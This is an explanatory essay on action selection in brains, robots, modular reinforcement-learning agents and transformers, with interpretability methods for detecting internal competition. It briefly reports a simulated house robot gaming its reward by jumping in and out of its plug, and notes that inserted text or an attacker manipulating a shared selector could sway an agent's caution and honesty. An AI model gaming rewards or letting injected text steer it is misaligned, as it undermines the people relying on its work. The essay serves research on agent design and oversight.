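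The robot had no component for hiding or foraging, though an observer would have said that it alternated between these two larger projects. It found a cylinder, picked it up, looked for a wall, followed it and put the cylinder down because each step changed what it sensed, which changed the action selected next. An orderly sequence of actions can therefore suggest a larger goal even when the agent has no component for that goal.

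The robot may also explain why, in the recordings, more output cells fire faster during movement than fire slower. When the model selected a behaviour, the winner's output fell and the average output of the four losers rose by 34% to 82%. If an animal usually has one winner and many losers, most of its output cells should fire more when it acts, which fits the recordings. It doesn't explain why exciting output cells made mice reach faster.

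One limitation is that the researchers set the weights by hand, adjusting them while watching the robot until it behaved sensibly. The experiment therefore shows that this circuit can run a robot with real sensors and motors, but a simpler selector might have done as well with the same tuning. Prescott and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Benoît Girard and others in which a version of the model beat a standard winner-take-all rule in a robot survival task, but both of those selectors were central.

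### When every claim is strong

To see how the selector fails, the researchers added 0.4 to the salience of every behaviour on every time step. The winner's average salience rose from 0.475 to 0.935, but its average lead over the strongest rival hardly changed. A rule that picked the largest number would choose the same behaviour with or without the extra 0.4.

With the basal ganglia model selecting its actions, the robot never got a cylinder to a nest, though it started to pick one up about 14 times in an average two-minute trial. It slowed down as it left the wall because the model had partly released wall-following and searching at the same time. When it found a cylinder, it backed up to make room for its arm, abandoned the attempt, searched, and found the same cylinder again.

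This happened because the busy signal ended too early. After backing away from a cylinder, the robot can no longer detect it, so the salience of picking it up falls and the salience of searching rises. The busy signal normally compensates for this change, but it depends on a clock that runs only while the selector sends feedback to the winning behaviour. With all saliences high, the model briefly released both behaviours, and in this circuit releasing a rival weakens the feedback to the winner. The clock stopped, the busy signal ended, and searching took over until the cylinder came back into view.

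The system dithered even though it had two separate mechanisms for persistence. One of them depended on the selector working cleanly, so it failed when the competition was closest. The brittleness therefore came as much from the connection between the selector and the behaviour as from the selector itself. A busy signal with its own clock might have prevented it.

Prescott and colleagues compare the breakdown to the behavior of animals with strong conflicting motives. Ethologists find that such animals may alternate between two actions, leave them unfinished or blend them. The likeness is real but not very specific, because the toy circuit with weak mutual inhibition also blends actions, and any selector without persistence can alternate.

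An engineer might prevent dithering with a lock that blocks competing actions until the current one is finished. Computer operating systems often work this way. But locks also cause failures. On the Mars Pathfinder mission in 1997, a low-priority task held a resource that an urgent task needed. Boosting the current action is less rigid than locking out its competitors, because a much stronger competing action can still interrupt it.

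### One learner or many

The robot's designers wrote its behaviours and weights themselves. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns by trial and error which actions bring numerical rewards. A common method, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(x, a) for taking action a in situation x. If the action brings reward r and leads to situation y, the method moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max_b Q(y, b)

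The second term is the value of the best next action, and γ, a number below 1, discounts rewards that come later.

Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, tried several selectors on a simulated house robot that had to put out fires, pick up dirt, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. Putting out a fire earned 5 points and picking up dirt earned 1, with penalties for obstructing the family or leaving a fire burning. The rewards were difficult to write, and under an earlier version the robot's best strategy was to jump in and out of the plug all day.

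| Selector | Modules | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None: a single Q-learner | 1 | 6.3 |
| Hand-written priorities: fire, then people, then dirt | – | 8.6 |
| Learned central switch | 5 | 13.6 |
| W-learning, each module sees part of the situation | 8 | 13.4 |
| W-learning, bids use the whole situation | 8 | 14.9 |
| Highest value wins | 8 | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 8 | 18.2 |

Every modular agent scored at least twice as much as the single learner, but the single learner had a much harder task. It had to estimate values across 1.2 million possible situations with small neural networks of ten hidden units each, while a module that only looked for dirt needed a short table. The gap may be due more to the limits of neural networks in 1996 than to the advantages of modules.

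Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, made a better-matched comparison. Their agent lived on a grid with a different resource near each corner and could see only the squares around it. It had to keep four internal levels, similar to blood sugar or hydration, near 5 as they steadily dropped. One version used a single network for all four needs. The other, modular version used four smaller networks, one per need, with the same total number of adjustable weights (about 1.09 million). The modular agent added up the four networks' values for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total.

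The modular agent's advantage was large when exploration was short and shrank when the single network had plenty of it. Agents of this kind usually begin with many random moves to find out what the world contains. The single network kept improving as the researchers lengthened this phase, up to 10,000 steps of a 30,000-step life. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with practically no random phase. The researchers measured performance only in the second half of each life, so the results leave out how the agents fared during the random moves, which would matter for an animal that could starve while exploring.

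They attribute this to each module exploring while the others are in control. When the hunger module moves the agent to a new corner, the thirst module also learns what is there. This works well on a grid where nothing can hurt the agent. In *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, Mahajan (2025) studied agents that combine several value functions to explore cautiously, and identified a trade-off between safety and efficiency when the functions conflict.

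Halfway through some runs, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The single network then lost control of the other three levels and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent kept them steady. This looks like strong evidence that modules make an agent more stable, but the reward formulas complicate it. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the levels from their targets, the single network was rewarded for reducing

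D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

and each module for reducing its own d². When the other levels are on target, correcting a deficit of 1 earns a reward of 1 under either formula. With the fourth level stuck 15 units too high, the same correction still earns the module 1 but earns the single network only about 0.002. The disturbance therefore removed nearly all of the single network's reward for looking after its other needs. A fairer control would be a single network rewarded with the sum of the modules' rewards. Without it, the experiment can't separate the benefit of separate networks from the benefit of separate rewards.

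*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), from the same team, tested more environments. Modular agents again explored without outside prompting and coped better when the world changed. They also kept performing well as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes the last two advantages to exploration and to more efficient internal representations. If so, those advantages should shrink when there are few needs, the world is stable and the single agent has time to explore.

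The title's "multiple selves" is a generous description of the modules. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes them as sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action. Each module has its own goal, and its values reflect the future as well as the present. But at least in the 2022 version, a module consists only of learned values for four moves. It doesn't plan, and it has no information about the other modules. It is closer to a subagent than a heuristic is, but much simpler than the person who hides the alarm clock.

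Modules can also share the same goal. In bootstrapped DQN, which *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses, several value functions learn the same task from different samples of experience. Such ensembles aim to make learning more stable, meaning that the agent keeps old skills while it learns new ones, but an agent that is stable in this sense could still dither.

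### How much should the selector know?

Humphrys's table also contains the second kind of comparison, or something close to it. The learned central switch was another Q-learner, which took the whole situation as input and learned from the overall score which module's action to use, while the modules only proposed actions. In the other schemes, each module attached a bid to its action, and a simple gate selected the action with the highest bid.

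The easiest bid is the module's own value for its favourite action. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed bidding the expected loss instead. Whenever module i fails to get its way, it moves its bid Wᵢ towards

Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − [rᵢ + γ · max_b Qᵢ(y, b)]

The first term is the module's expected return from its own action aᵢ. The bracket is the reward it received after another module's action, plus its expected return from the resulting state. Control of a situation therefore goes to the module that would lose the most without it.

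An example from Humphrys shows why the selection rule can matter. Suppose one module values action 1 at 1.1 and action 2 at 1.0, while another values them at 0 and 0.9. If the highest value wins, the agent takes action 1, and the modules collect a total of 1.1. If each module instead bids the amount it would lose if the other module's preferred action were taken, the first bids 0.1 and the second bids 0.9. The agent then takes action 2, and the modules collect a total of 1.9.

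To keep the rule stable, only losers change their bids. A winner loses nothing, so if it updated too, its bid would sink towards zero until another module overtook it, and then that module's bid would sink in turn. With the winner's bid frozen, each situation eventually has one module that always wins. Humphrys sketched a proof of this for worlds with a finite number of situations.

In negotiated W-learning, the best performer, modules could compute their bids instead of learning them. They could all evaluate the same set of moves, so each could immediately work out what it would lose under the current leader's action. If a module's loss exceeded the leader's bid, that module became the new leader and the comparison started again. With eight modules this could take up to nine rounds, but over about 40,000 steps it took 2.3 on average and never more than five.

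On these scores, the best bidding scheme beat the learned switch by 18.2 to 13.6, but the bidders had two advantages. They had eight modules, while the switch had five. Humphrys also used a genetic algorithm, a search that mimics natural selection, to find reward sizes that gave the modules well-balanced bids, judging each combination by the overall score. The switch got no such search. Even with these advantages, basic W-learning scored slightly below the switch, though it stored about 1,600 numbers, where the switch would have needed 9.6 million if it had used a table.

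It is also doubtful that this tests central against distributed selection. Humphrys describes the bidding schemes as decentralised, and the modules do compute their own bids, but a gate connected to every module still compares the bids and passes one action to the body. This closely resembles Redgrave and colleagues' central switch, which receives saliences computed by other systems. The learned switch is more centralised because it also computes how much each module's action is worth. Humphrys therefore compared computing salience in the modules with computing it in the switch. Negotiated W-learning comes nearest to distributed selection, since each bid depends on the action the current leader proposes, but it still needs something to find the highest bid.

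Dulberg and colleagues didn't vary the selector. Their modular agents always added the modules' values, and the paper leaves more complex arbitrators to future work. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would keep the modules and their training the same and change only whether the modules send bids to a common gate or inhibit one another.

### Dithering without a boost

Adding up values is one of the two rules that Humphrys described in 1996 but did not test. He expected that rules that try to satisfy most modules at once could cause dithering, because the agent would not pursue any goal to its end. He expected that letting the highest value win would keep the agent on one goal but make it miss opportunities. He thought W-learning might be a good compromise. He based these expectations on the form of the rules, and his experiments measured points, not how often the agent switched.

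In Marvin Minsky's version of the animal that dithers between eating and drinking, the food is in the north and the water is in the south, so every switch requires a long walk. Humphrys replied that modules trained by Q-learning can avoid dithering without a special boost, because their bids depend on how soon a reward will come.

Suppose eating is worth 1, drinking is worth 1.2, each future step reduces a reward by 10%, and only the next reward counts. Halfway between food and water, with five steps to either, the bid for drinking is 0.71 and the bid for eating is 0.59, so the animal heads for the water. After one step the bids are 0.79 and 0.53, and the gap keeps growing. If the animal had started at the food, with the water ten steps away, the bid for drinking would have been only 0.42, and the animal would have kept eating until another mouthful was worth less than that. The distance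 between the rewards makes the animal persist with one action. It would not help if food and water were side by side, where switching wastes little anyway, or if two actions alternated in one place, like the robot's searching and gripping.

Adding the modules' values can produce a different failure, in which the agent does nothing. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars identified the cause in 2003. Ordinary Q-learning calculates each module's values as if that module will also choose the next move. If food is on the left and water is on the right, each is worth 1, and taking one removes the other, then with γ at 0.9 each module's value for waiting a step is 0.9, because it could still get its reward afterwards. Waiting therefore scores 1.8 in total and going either way scores 1, so the agent waits forever.

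Dulberg and colleagues' agents evidently didn't get stuck like this. They used a γ of 0.5, which would make waiting worth no more than going, and their resources never ran out. The study shows that a sum of values can keep four internal levels steady under those conditions. Dulberg and colleagues didn't report how often the agents changed direction between resources, so the study doesn't test for dithering.

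### A monitor for language-model plans

An agent can also be divided into separate calls to a language model, each with its own job. Taylor Webb, Shanka Mondal and Ida Momennejad published a planner of this kind in *Nature Communications* in 2025. One module breaks a task into smaller goals, another proposes actions, and others predict and evaluate the results. A monitor checks each proposed action against the rules of the task. If the action is illegal, the monitor returns an explanation, and the proposing module tries again.

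One of the tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The language model alone often proposed illegal moves. The planner avoided them with the monitor in place, but when the researchers removed it, the planner made illegal moves again and solved fewer puzzles. Removing a monitor should do less harm when the model seldom breaks the rules.

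The researchers modelled the monitor on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that many neuroscientists think detects conflict between responses. In the planner, though, the conflict is between a proposed move and a rule. The monitor doesn't compare proposals from modules with different goals, and it can reject a move without assessing which legal move is best. Its benefit is evidence for checking an agent's proposals before the agent acts on them. A planner with two legal moves that serve different goals would still need another way to choose between them.

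## Reasoning from brains to AI agents

The argument from brains to AI agents is roughly that a capable agent should either develop a central selector or behave erratically. A central selector may be what stops an animal from freezing, dithering or trying to do two things at once, and a trained network also contains competing influences on a single output.

Each step is open to question, including the description of the animal. Even for humans, researchers do not agree on whether the competing parts are agents.

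### One agent or several

The disagreement is clear in the LessWrong discussion of the post *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*. The post describes someone who wants caffeine and starts a mental subprocess to get coffee. The coffee machine is broken, so the person settles for tea, and the coffee subprocess should stop. If it were an unrestrained agent, it would keep pushing for a walk to the coffee shop and might sabotage whatever stood in its way. The post proposes that brains have developed ways to restrain such subprocesses, including blind spots and kill-switches.

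A commenter named Mateusz doubted that getting coffee involves a second agent. On this view, a person has roughly one system that works backwards from a desired outcome to the choices that would bring it about, and the desired outcome changes while the system stays the same. Another commenter, Seth, who had spent a couple of decades in computational cognitive neuroscience, agreed that a person is one agent that switches between goals. Seth argued that strategic thinking needs the brain's higher areas to work together, so the brain can plan for only one goal at a time, though other goals still compete for attention in parallel.

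People can plan against their later selves, because the whole system works for whichever goal is in focus. Mateusz linked to an example of someone who wanted to save money but also wanted pizza, and felt tempted to order quickly, before noticing that it would cost money.

One objection was that people deceive themselves. They often seek status without quite knowing it, which looks like that goal working against another, such as accurate self-knowledge. Seth replied that this competition is effective but involves no multi-step reasoning. Suppose someone has learned that forceful comments online bring unpleasant replies and that insightful ones bring praise. As they draft a comment, the reward they expect rises and falls with each change of wording, and at a low point they close the website. It may feel as if a fear of criticism had planned to stop the comment, but they close the website because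 doing so has been rewarding before.

Others thought Seth underestimated the amount of background computation. One example was bedtime, when tiredness and the need for a good day tomorrow both favour sleep, while a wish to put tomorrow off favours staying up. These drives seem to be active at the same time and to conflict. Seth accepted that a lot of meaningful computation happens in parallel but doubted that it was intentional. Mateusz guessed, without much confidence, that drives do about a thousandth as much modelling and planning as the whole person.

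The evidence on both sides is thin. Seth called the neuroscience indirect, and the others relied largely on introspection, which can't easily distinguish two planners from one planner that receives conflicting votes. To support parallel subagents, an experiment would have to show two plans for opposite outcomes developing at once, each adjusting to the other. Until one does, the one-agent view is the simpler explanation. It still allows plenty of internal conflict, because rival goals can compete without each having its own planner.

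Kaj Sotala uses the word "subagent" more loosely. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, even a habit of checking the phone when bored counts as one. Different subsystems send bids for and against actions to the basal ganglia, which choose among them much as Redgrave and colleagues proposed. Reinforcement learning gives some bids more weight than others. People fail to drop a bad habit because enough influential subsystems do not rate a change as better.

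Sotala emphasizes "protectors", subagents that block behaviour that once led to disaster. In one example, each new protector deals with a problem that the previous one caused. An imaginary man called Eric learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with anyone, so his first protector stops him from disagreeing. As an adult he agrees to far too much, so he develops a second protector that keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. When this isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an excuse for not keeping his promises.

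If a subagent must have its own goal and plan how to reach it, the phone habit is only a heuristic. Eric's protectors come closer to being subagents, since each steers him away from an outcome, but learned avoidance could explain all three without planning. Sotala and Seth therefore disagree less about the mind than their different terms suggest.

### Committees, contracts and shards

John Wentworth came to the idea of subagents through economics. *Why Subagents?* describes a committee of two that chooses a pizza and changes its order only if neither member objects. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. No utility function, meaning a fixed score for each outcome, properly describes this behaviour, yet the committee never loses money by paying for trades that lead back to where it started. Wentworth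 argued that such a committee can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options.

The committee has persistence but no selector, and its vetoes work like the locks in an operating system. An animal that worked this way could die of thirst beside its food, because the member responsible for feeding would veto every step away from it. The argument also concerns only how to describe a system's choices, so a system could choose as a committee would without containing any members.

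Wentworth later decided that the original argument had missed something. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni. Both can gain from a contract in which each gives up his veto with a certain probability, set so that they have anchovy as often as before but pepperoni more often and mushroom less. Enough contracts of this kind make the committee act like a single agent with one ranking.

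According to the post, the members don't have to be clever enough to negotiate, because evolution or the training of a neural network could adjust their preferences instead. The argument isn't presented as a rigorous proof, and the contract may fail if the members expect different offers. But the argument gives a reason to think that internal conflict is wasteful and that optimization will tend to remove it.

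Shard theory applies similar ideas to both brains and networks. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc. Reward forms these influences, which Turner and Pope call shards. If a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke, making them more likely in similar situations. *Shard Theory*, a reference page for the research programme, extends the definition to computations that steer behaviour in artificial networks.

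In shard theory, shards bid for plans, and a planner somehow combines the bids. A shard can be as simple as a heuristic, and the theory's proponents didn't imagine that each one had its own model of the world. They did expect the more strategic shards to gain influence. For example, a shard for staying healthy might steer a person away from the sweet shop, so that the shard for sweets is never activated or reinforced further. This could make an agent more unified without a built-in selector.

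Critics complained that the theory lacked a precise definition of a shard and a procedure for finding one in a network. Seth called it "incomplete and somewhat wrong". More important here, the theory doesn't specify how the bids become an action, which the basal ganglia theory is meant to explain for brains. Shard theory therefore can't by itself support a prediction that networks will have a central selector.

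Pope defended comparing brains to networks in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Pope said that both learn mostly by predicting what they will sense next, and that a smaller amount of reinforcement learning then directs what they have learned. But Pope also warned that deep learning is very difficult to reason about by analogy. These claims are compatible because similar learning could produce similar competitors in brains and networks, but the case for a central selector also depends on the wiring and on what the competitors have to share.

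### What changes in a transformer

No experiment has tested the whole comparison between a brain's selector and a transformer. The points below about wiring, timing and persistence are mostly inferences from the architecture.

The wiring advantage of a central switch largely disappears in a transformer, because all the layers share the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) calls this stream a shared memory. A newly learned heuristic that writes to the stream can affect every later layer without a separate link to each competing heuristic, whether or not the network has a central switch.

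Unlike competitors in a brain, two competing components of a transformer can't inhibit each other in a loop while the network computes a token, because the layers run in order. An attention head in layer 20 can cancel what a head in layer 5 has written, but not the reverse, and if two heads are in the same layer, neither can act on the other's output.

Successive layers could imitate such a loop by repeating the same calculation. Suppose each layer advances the competition by half a unit of time in the toy circuit with feeding at 0.60, drinking at 0.55 and an inhibition factor of 1.2. Drinking then reaches zero at the twelfth layer. A 32-layer network has enough layers for this, but a closer contest would need more, while an animal can take longer to decide.

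The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, writing with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also suggest that a language model's depth could stand in for some of the brain's recurrent activity. They add that generating text one token at a time creates a real loop.

The need for a single output carries over from brains to AI agents. A language model produces one token at a time, and an agent can't both delete a file and keep it. The random draw that picks each token resembles a central selector, but it has no information about the goals the tokens serve and keeps no state of its own between draws.

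Suppose an agent has two plans, and each of its next ten steps could follow either one. If each step had a 60% chance of following the first plan, regardless of earlier steps, the agent would switch plans about four times on average and would keep to one plan throughout in fewer than 1% of runs. If the most recent step raised the logit of the plan it followed by 4, the agent would keep to one plan throughout in about 85% of runs.

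Text the agent has already written can provide this boost. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* relays anecdotes about stories written by base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. A character announces that whatever appears in a magic book will affect the rest of the story, then writes in the book. The words steer the story because they become part of the model's input. Similarly, an agent that has written "first I will fix the login page" is more likely to work on that page.

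This form of persistence is easier to tamper with than a feedback loop in the brain. A plan can disappear when the harness shortens the history to save space, and a sentence inserted by someone else can influence later steps too. That influence has limits. When Gurnee and colleagues began a model's reply with words that went against its usual preferences, they found signs of the word "but" in its internal activity.

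### A workspace is not yet a selector

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that might make a language model more centralized than its wiring suggests. They began with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, and that these share a small amount of information through a common workspace. Seth's claim that people can strategize for only one goal at a time relies on the same idea.

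For each token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers measured how activity in the residual stream changed the chance that the model would produce that token, immediately or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. They called the resulting set of directions in the stream the J-space. The model could report the concepts represented there and use them for reasoning, including concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

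One experiment replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language and "the franc" when asked for the currency before the euro, but it continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the J-space more broadly left the model fluent but damaged its more complex reasoning. A lot of behaviour can therefore bypass the workspace, as one would expect if routine heuristics influence the output directly.

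Some results look like competition. According to Dehaene and Naccache, when an input was ambiguous, the early layers represented the ambiguity and the J-space then quickly settled on one interpretation. They also describe a test in which the model read a passage mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the representation of "France" from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the first task, but in the second the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. The model seems to need that representation to avoid giving the obvious answer.

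Holding back an obvious answer is part of what a selector does, but this experiment removed one concept and affected one answer, so it didn't identify a component that settles many different conflicts. In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors found strong evidence that some representations are unusually accessible, but weaker evidence that they belong to a single unified stream. They wanted evidence of shared mechanisms that control what enters that stream. Without such mechanisms, the workspace could be a collection of useful signals, each with its own route in and out.

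The limit on capacity is also looser than Seth's argument requires. The J-space holds about 25 active concepts at a time, but many overlap, and Dehaene and Naccache report that they amount to perhaps six separate ideas across the layers. That may be enough to hold parts of two plans. Even a strict limit would determine only which information is widely available, not which action goes ahead.

### One training process, many mechanisms

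An animal's hunger and fear have partly separate circuits, and no process within its lifetime rewrites both from scratch to make them agree. In a neural network, each training update can change all the weights to improve the same score. If two heuristics repeatedly interfere with each other, training should weaken one, limit them to different situations, or produce a rule for trading them off. Such changes would play the role of Wentworth's contract. Conflict should then remain mainly where training was inconsistent or never made the two heuristics compete.

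An agent might have to finish a project on time and within budget. If its training included thousands of projects with a consistent penalty for overspending, it may have learned a single policy for balancing the two goals. If it learned about deadlines from one set of tasks and about budgets from another, it may have no common scale for weighing them the first time a task involves both.

This argument predicts a merged policy, but the mechanisms behind that policy can remain separate. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models' use of several mechanisms in parallel as a difference from human cognition. Training creates no pressure to remove a second route to the right answer if both routes help. The routes may give the same answer on familiar inputs but different answers on unusual ones, so a network can have a unified policy in training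 and still show conflict later.

Uncertain output can also look like conflict when none exists. If half the writers in the training data answer yes to a question and half answer no, the best prediction gives each answer a probability of 50%. A single accurate predictor would do this even if no part of it favoured either answer.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then talk to. One of its examples is a base model's story about David, who must decide whether to recommend a friend for a job he wants himself. David is torn between loyalty and ambition, but an author can write a torn character without being torn. An assistant's reply, whether it reports feeling pulled in two directions or sounds calm, is therefore weak evidence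 about whether two processes are competing in the model.

Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to ascribe goals to the Assistant but can be a mistake to ascribe them to the network that produces it. They leave open whether the network has its own aims. On one view, the network acts out the Assistant for hidden reasons, so two agents in the same network could conflict. On another, the network is a neutral simulator and the Assistant is the only agent, so any conflict would be within the Assistant.

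Training may not make the character consistent either. *LLMs roleplay characters* says the Assistant has to be truthful and cheerful, refuse certain requests and avoid giving offence, among other things. The post argues that the major companies other than Anthropic make almost no effort to turn these demands into a coherent character. If so, good places to look for conflict are situations where the demands clash, such as when some people will find a truthful answer offensive.

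### Predictions that could tell the designs apart

Three tests on an AI agent should give different results for the two designs, but the robot experiments and the toy circuit show why no single result would be enough to tell the designs apart.

| Test | Central selector | Distributed selection | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two options almost equally attractive | One takes over fully | Blends or dithering | Strong mutual inhibition also gives clean switching; a central selector without persistence can dither |
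| Compare many options in pairs | One scale predicts every result | The order may depend on the pair | Joint training could produce one scale without a selector |
| Disable a small component | Many unrelated choices change | Choices of one kind change | The component may do something more basic, such as reading the prompt |

Blends are hard to identify because the agent outputs whole tokens, so its output doesn't show when two options were close at a single step. Over many steps, a blend could be a program that combines half of one repair with half of another, incompatible one. Renting a mid-priced computer doesn't count as a blend, because it may be the best way to meet both a deadline and a budget.

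Disabling the suspected selector should be the most informative test if researchers add a control. They would give the agent tasks with two attractive options, then tasks with only one. An agent that has lost its selector but kept its skills should do badly mainly when there are two options. If it fails at both kinds of task, the component probably does more than choose, although the agent would also fail at both if disabling the selector left every action blocked. Disabling a central selector should also affect unrelated choices, such as which tool to use and whether to refuse a request.

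### Stability and the single point of failure

The best argument for centralization is that a common scale prevents circular choices. Suppose an agent learns each comparison separately and comes to favour thoroughness over speed, speed over thrift, and thrift over thoroughness. Another option can always displace what it is doing, so it may use up its budget changing course. This can't happen if each option has a single score that doesn't depend on which rivals are present. A single selector could also make the agent persist with whatever it chose, and adding a new behaviour wouldn't require adjusting it against each old one. Eric's protectors had no such selector, and each local repair created the need for another.

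Centralization could also make an agent easier to supervise. If every action had to pass through the selector, engineers could monitor it and see which options were nearly chosen. That condition is hard to meet in a transformer, because any layer can write to the residual stream that determines the output.

The best argument against centralized selection is that a fault in the shared component can affect every choice. Ten competitors form 45 pairs. A bad connection between two of them disturbs one pair, an error in one competitor's salience disturbs nine, and a fault in the shared comparison can disturb all 45. An attacker who learned to manipulate that comparison could affect the agent's caution, honesty and spending through one weakness. The agent might also make the wrong choice without hesitating, so its decisiveness would be weak evidence that it was choosing well.

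Marvin Minsky made a related argument in *The Society of Mind*, which Sotala quotes. Minsky once stayed awake to work by imagining that a rival was about to solve the same problem, because anger held off sleep. He argued that people would wear out their bodies if the part of the mind responsible for work could switch off sleep directly, so evolution must have kept any one part from taking control of all the others. This is an argument against a competitor that can take over the selector, more than against a selector that treats competitors fairly. But the two may be hard to separate in a trained network, since the same training shapes the competitors and whatever compares them.

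An engineer could keep the common scale and still limit the damage by adding an independent check that can block an action but can't choose one. The check would need different training and inputs, or the same error could affect both. It would also bring back the committee's problem, because if it blocked too many actions, the agent would keep doing whatever it was already doing.

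## How to detect internal competition, tested on small networks

An agent's output shows little about how strongly its parts disagree. Suppose a network chooses between two moves. One process raises the first move's score relative to the second by 0.4, and another lowers it by 0.2. The first move then leads by 0.2, which softmax turns into a 55% preference. If the processes instead contributed +3.2 and −3.0, the lead and the preference would be the same, even though the opposing contributions would be about ten times as large in total.

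The larger conflict makes the choice more fragile. If the opposing process weakens by a tenth, the preference stays at about 55% in the mild case but rises to 62% in the severe one. If the process stops altogether, the preference rises to 60% in the mild case and 96% in the severe one. Researchers could not have predicted this difference from the original outputs, so they have to look inside the network, which they can do most thoroughly when it is small.

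### Probes, attribution, ablation and patching

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, a probe used the 32 numbers that a layer held for that square to predict whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. With five possible answers, the probe had only 160 weights, too few to work out much by itself. Probes trained on the board alone did far worse, so the network itself must have computed most of the information.

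A probe can read information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans their probes had located. These edits could steer the agent into carrying out different plans.

Attribution divides an output score among the components that contributed to it. This is straightforward in a transformer, where each logit is a sum, but the result depends heavily on how researchers treat the signs of the contributions. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counted the components needed to account for 90% of a typical prediction in a small language model. The count was 53 when positive and negative contributions could cancel, and 23,971 when their sizes were added regardless of sign.

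Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. For a net contribution of 1, that means about 8 in favour and 7 against. Opposition this large doesn't by itself show conflict, because Oskin found much the same opposition to tokens that weren't in contention. Oskin compared pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but led to different confident predictions. In Oskin's main model, the contributions against a token that had lost were 0.96 times as large as the contributions for it. The ratio was 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random one.

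About three quarters of these pushes in the main model came from constant amounts that components add at every position, whatever the text. A large gross total is therefore weak evidence of conflict until researchers compare it with the total for an irrelevant token. In the two-move example, the push of −3.0 would be informative only if the process behind it usually pushed much less.

Ablation tests whether a component affects the output by switching it off. Researchers can set its activity to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated input. Patching is more precise. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, then copy a component's activity from one run into the other. If the output changes to match the run that the activity came from, the component carries information about that detail. Path patching limits the change to a single route, such as the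 one from a first-layer attention head to a second-layer head.

### Four questions about a suspected contest

Together, these tools can answer four questions:

1. Are the rivals active at the same time?
2. Does each rival suppress the other?
3. Does removing the suppression free the loser?
4. Does one shared component settle many different contests?

Whether researchers detect simultaneous activity depends on when they measure it. In the toy circuit, drinking had a salience of 0.55 but ended with an activity of zero. A researcher who measured only the final activity would have concluded that nothing had competed with feeding.

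Internal competition requires each rival to suppress the other. According to *Choice selective inhibition drives stability and competition in decision circuits*, inhibitory cells that respond to one choice may either sharpen the competition or stabilize the circuit. Finding such cells therefore isn't enough to show competition, since they may mostly restrain their own side. A better test is to raise each rival's activity in turn and see whether the other's falls.

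Once the suppression is removed, the loser should become active. With w set to zero in the toy circuit, feeding settles at 0.60 and drinking at 0.55. A loser that stays inactive either had no support of its own or was held back by something else.

A central switch and mutual inhibition can both produce rivals that are active at the same time, suppression of the losers, and their release when the suppression is removed. With a central switch, the suppression passes through the switch, so disabling it frees the losers just as cutting direct links between rivals would. Only looking for a shared component can distinguish central from distributed selection. Disabling that component should affect contests between many different rivals, but the network should still perform well when it has only one option.

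### Plans in a box-pushing network

The most detailed test case so far is also a Sokoban network. A player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to plan ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over two billion moves, with no built-in model of how the game works. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 with every move.

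The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that corresponds to the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they called path channels, held planned moves. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the agent will later push a box down from there. The other 37 channels mostly marked the targets, held the next move or had no clear meaning.

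A plan starts as small marks beside the boxes, the agent and the targets. The network extends these marks with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies to every square and its neighbours. Some kernels extend a path forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, usually one square at a time. The kernels that continue a path straight are stronger than those that turn it, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it.

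Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last steps. On one level, a path grew from the target to a junction, continued upwards, turned right and hit a wall. The negative numbers weakened this path back to the junction, where a weaker alternative then replaced it. When the researchers forced the numbers near the wall to be positive, the failed path survived and the network planned a route through the wall.

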